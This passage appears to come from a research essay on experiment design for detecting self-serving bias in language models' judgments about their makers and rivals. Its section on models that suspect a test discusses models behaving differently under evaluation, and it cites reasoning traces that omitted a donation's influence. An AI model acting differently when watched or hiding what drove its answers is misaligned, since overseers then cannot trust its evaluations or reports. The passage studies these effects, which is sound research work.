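One way to create such a control is to remove the names. Christian and Mazor (2026) used this method to study racial and gender bias in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each model's answers with those of a copy that had not seen the applicant's race or gender. This measures how the information affected each decision, which is impossible with a person.

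Telling a model to ignore information is a poor substitute for withholding it. Knowing race and gender changed GPT-4.1's log odds of answering "yes" by an average of 3.85 in either direction. When the prompt told it to ignore them, its log odds differed from those of a copy without the information by an average of 4.64. When the prompt asked what it would have decided without knowing, the average difference was 9.24. These instructions reduced some of the systematic preferences between groups, but they did not reproduce the decisions of a model that lacked the information. A model told to disregard its own interests may likewise differ from one that does not know its interests are involved.

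Removing a system's name also makes a report less specific. An invented system with its own name may be a better match for a named rival, so a careful experiment would include both an unnamed system and an invented one.

### Evidence that is not equally strong

Using the same reports for both subjects keeps some mistakes about the strength of the evidence from distorting the self-serving gap. Suppose a failed inspection is twice as informative as the experimenter thinks, and the model weighs everything correctly. The model will then appear to give bad news a weight of 2 and good news a weight of 1 for both subjects. The self-serving differences for the two subjects are −1 and +1, which average to zero. But the negativity gap comes out as 1 when it should be zero.

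The protection fails when the same report supports different conclusions about different companies. For example, if one company publishes every fault and another hides most of its own, a single published fault may be stronger evidence about the secretive company than about the open one.

Stating the inspector's accuracy should help, but models do not always use such information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, had 13 models choose between conflicting sources with different records of accuracy. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B could both almost always identify the source with the better record. When the researchers swapped the records, GPT-6 Sol always switched to the source that now had the better one, while Qwen's choices did not change. Checking that a model understands the inspector's accuracy therefore does not show that the model will use it when updating.

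A more effective check is to run the experiment on models from two makers, using each maker as the other's rival. Suppose the public record justifies a gap of 0.1 in Anthropic's favour over OpenAI. If Claude and GPT both have a true self-serving gap of 0.2, Claude's measured gap is 0.3 and GPT's is 0.1. The average is still 0.2. But the same two results would appear if the public record favoured neither company and Claude were more self-serving than GPT, so the results alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

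With more judges, an experimenter can subtract what their judgments have in common. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) did this for scores of three models' answers to the same questions. The calculation removed the difficulty of each question, differences in human-rated quality, and any preference shared by judges from other model families. No family showed a significant preference for its own answers, and the largest remaining effect was 0.035 standard deviations. The same subtraction would work for the weights that judges give to evidence.

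### Priors that only look equal

Two priors of 80% can shift by different amounts after the same report, as the earlier coin example showed. Li and colleagues tested this in models by presenting the same 64 coin tosses as a written-out sequence and as a total. They selected cases in which a model's estimates from the two formats agreed to within 0.02, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of six models, the estimate based on the total moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the sequence. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the sequence moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the total. Only in Qwen3-32B did both move by about the same amount.

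They measured how firmly a model held an estimate by varying the share of heads in the old tosses, π, and in the new ones, κ:

$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa.$$

Here *a* measures how much the old tosses still influence the estimate, and *S* measures how much the new ones do. With *m* new tosses, the firmness of the estimate is *ma*/*S*. For a Bayesian who saw 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 0.78 and *S* is 0.195, so the firmness is 64.

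The format mattered less in some of the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon treated both formats as worth about 64 tosses, but GPT-6 Sol gave the total only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the sequence. These results all concern coins, whereas a model's opinion of its maker rests on much messier evidence from training.

If we equalise the priors by telling the model to assume 80%, it may ignore new evidence. When Li and colleagues told models to assume a certain chance of heads and asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, no model revised its answer after seeing new tosses. The models apparently treated the number as a rule. In an experiment on self-interest, this could look like a refusal to accept criticism.

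A supplied prior can also have too little effect, as it did in the intensive-care experiment. In nearly 30% of its cases, the model's new estimate fell at some point as the supplied prior increased. An experimenter therefore has to measure the prior the model expresses. It is better to supply matching background evidence for both subjects, in the same format, and let the model write out the totals before it answers.

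Unequal firmness can produce a false self-serving gap even in the crossed design. Suppose a model has only negativity bias, with weights of 0.8 for good news and 1.2 for bad. If it holds its opinion of itself more firmly, both weights might halve for news about itself, to 0.4 and 0.6. The two differences are then −0.2 and +0.4, which average to 0.1, although the model does not favour itself.

The mistake is visible when the weights are compared as ratios. For news about the model, the favourable weight divided by the unfavourable one is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. For news about the rival, it is 1.2/0.8, or three-halves. The product of the two ratios is 1, as it should be for a model with no self-serving asymmetry. In the worked example, the product is about 1.52.

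### When errors do not simply add up

Ratios are right when errors multiply and differences when they add, but nobody knows in advance how errors combine in a given model. Suppose unequal firmness lowers both weights for news about the model by 0.3 instead of halving them. The weights become 0.5 and 0.9, and the average difference is correctly zero, but the product of the ratios is 0.83, which wrongly suggests that the model is biased against itself. If differences and ratios lead to opposite conclusions, the experimenter should not claim to have found a self-serving asymmetry.

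An error may also appear only in combination with another. A model might discount criticism of itself only when the criticism is alarming, or only when it already rates itself highly. The overall self-serving gap would then be an average of cases with a strong bias and cases with none. A crossed design includes every combination, so the experimenter can calculate the gap separately for alarming and harmless reports, and for high and low priors.

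Reasoning can change the size of an effect too. Migliarini and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B reversed its decision to suit its role in 85.6% of scenarios when it answered immediately and in 41.6% when it reasoned first. Random answers cannot explain these rates, because a model that tossed a coin would reverse in favour of its role in 25% of scenarios and against it in another 25%, but reversals against the role were extremely rare.

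### How the experimenter asks for the probability

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, October 2026) showed how much the presentation of evidence can affect an update. Models read a short description of a scene and judged the probability of a statement about it. They then read a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang asked for every probability in a separate conversation, so the models never saw their earlier answers.

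In 13 of 15 combinations of model and settings, the model moved less in the expected direction when the sentence was hearsay. The size of the reduction could depend on whether the evidence supported or opposed the statement. The table gives average changes in percentage points.

| Model | Learned, supporting | Learned, opposing | Hearsay, supporting | Hearsay, opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | −24.7 | +23.3 | −16.5 |
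| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | −18.6 | +24.0 | −13.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B | +14.4 | −25.6 | +4.7 | −25.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | +27.9 | −28.7 | +24.9 | −23.5 |

The supporting and opposing sentences may have differed in strength, so the gap between them does not show a bias. But each sentence was the same in both presentations, so the wording of the presentation must have caused any systematic change in the gap. Jhang broke the results down this way after seeing them, and the analysis needs repeating.

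Presenting reports as coming from different kinds of source could easily produce apparent favouritism. Suppose an experimenter presents praise of a model as an established result and criticism as something a user said. If GPT-6.1 Sol reacted as it did in Jhang's experiment, it would move 25.9 points after the praise and 16.5 after the criticism. If both were presented as established, the difference would be only 1.2 points. Reports about the model and its rival therefore need the same kind of source as well as the same content.

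Jhang also compared a single probability with the weighted average of five estimates. Asking for five reduced extreme answers, which are a problem because log odds are infinite at 0 and 100%. In OLMo-2, the share of answers at or below 5%, or at or above 95%, fell from 42% to 4.9%. But its answers also moved less in the expected direction, by an average of 6.3 points instead of 20, and they moved in the wrong direction about 40% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, extreme answers fell from 24% to 17.5% with no clear loss of movement. The method may therefore suit strong models but make the measurement unreliable in weak ones.

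Rounding is a less obvious problem, and it distorts the measure of confirmation bias. Jhang notes earlier research in which models mostly stated their confidence in multiples of five. Suppose a perfect reasoner starts at 80% and receives evidence of 3 to 1. If the evidence is supporting, it rounds 92.3% to 90%, and if opposing, it rounds 57.1% to 55%. Its apparent evidence weights are then 0.74 and 1.08, so it seems to overreact to opposing evidence. The rounding affects both subjects equally, so the self-serving gap doesn't change. Allowing decimals, as Jhang did, or using several different priors would reduce the problem.

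Single answers can also be unreliable. When Jhang repeated prompts, the two answers to each prompt differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. Ansari and colleagues ran each medical judge only once under each condition, so their results do not show how much a judge's self-preference varies from run to run.

### The order of evidence and questions

The order in which a model reads two reports can affect its judgment more than their content. When Zhang and colleagues changed the order of conflicting accounts, the share of choices for one answer shifted by 44 points in Qwen3.5-27B and by 39 points in the opposite direction in InternVL3.5-14B. GPT-6 Sol's choices barely changed. If an experiment always put the report about the judging model before the one about its rival, the order alone would make some models look loyal and others disloyal.

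Giving each report in its own conversation avoids most of this. If a model has to compare two reports directly, each should come first in half of the trials. Good and bad news should also be equally common, since people in Coutts's experiment gave less weight to whichever kind they had seen less often.

The order of the questions can also change a model's answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people with two models on questions involving gender and occupations, such as whether a man is a pilot. Asking for the strength of the evidence first, before the prior and updated probabilities, changed the models' probabilities but not people's. An experimenter who wants a model's own rating of the evidence should therefore ask for it in a separate conversation.

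### Models that suspect a test

Even in a crossed design, a model may behave differently because it suspects a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this the blind spot of any method that relies on behaviour. It cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, so counting such remarks is a poor way to decide which results to trust.

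The effect on the comparison depends on what triggers the suspicion. If every prompt looks like a test, a model might weigh all the evidence carefully and show no bias, then favour itself in ordinary use. If only its own name makes it suspicious, it might be too hard on itself while still being unfair to its rival. In the worked example, suppose the judge reverses its favouritism for news about itself. Its weights for that news become 0.7 for good and 1.3 for bad, the same as for the rival. The self-serving gap is zero, and the judge seems to have only a negativity bias. A neutral subject would reveal the problem, because the judge would give bad news about it only 0.4 more weight than good news, compared with 0.6 for itself and the rival.

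Experimenters can also add a note to half of the prompts saying that the model is being evaluated. A note like this reduced bias in Betley and colleagues' donation task. If the note shrinks the self-serving gap, the model may already suspect a test in the prompts without the note, which would make the gap there smaller than it would otherwise be. If the note changes nothing, the model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test without being told.

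### Different reasoning with the same result

Some explanations remain hard to separate even with good measurements. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) points out that an analyst who honestly applies a strong prior and one who looks for evidence to support a favoured answer can reach the same conclusion. It recommends examining the intermediate steps of the analysis, such as which evidence an agent searches for and leaves out.

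A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than a record of what it searched for, recalculated or left out. Betley and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning in the donation task usually described the estimate as honest and almost never mentioned the donation's influence.

An experiment can also use evidence for which the correct update does not depend on the prior. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) did this with people on political topics. Participants gave their median estimate of a quantity, the number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told them the truth was higher or lower, and they judged whether the source was truthful.

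Suppose a source tells a person whether the true answer is higher or lower than their median guess, and the source either always tells the truth or always says the opposite. The person thinks the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower, so by their own estimate a truthful source and a lying one each have a 50% chance of saying "higher". The message therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the person's trust in the source. Thaler found that people's trust did change, in ways that fitted their political preferences, on topics including immigration, crime and climate change.

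The same method could test a model's trust in reports about its maker. The experimenter would ask the model for its median estimate of the number of serious faults in the maker's system, then have a source say that the true number is higher or lower. The test works even if the model has very different priors about its maker and a rival, because the correct change in trust is zero for both. Both answers agree equally well with the model's prior, so confirmation bias has little effect.

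The method still depends on the stated median being accurate. If a model gives a median of 10 faults but considers a higher number more likely, it should trust a source that reports "higher" more than one that reports "lower". The experimenter can check this by asking, in a separate conversation, for the probability that the true number exceeds 10. Negativity bias could also make the model trust any source that reports more faults, whichever company it concerns, so the test also needs a rival and a neutral company.
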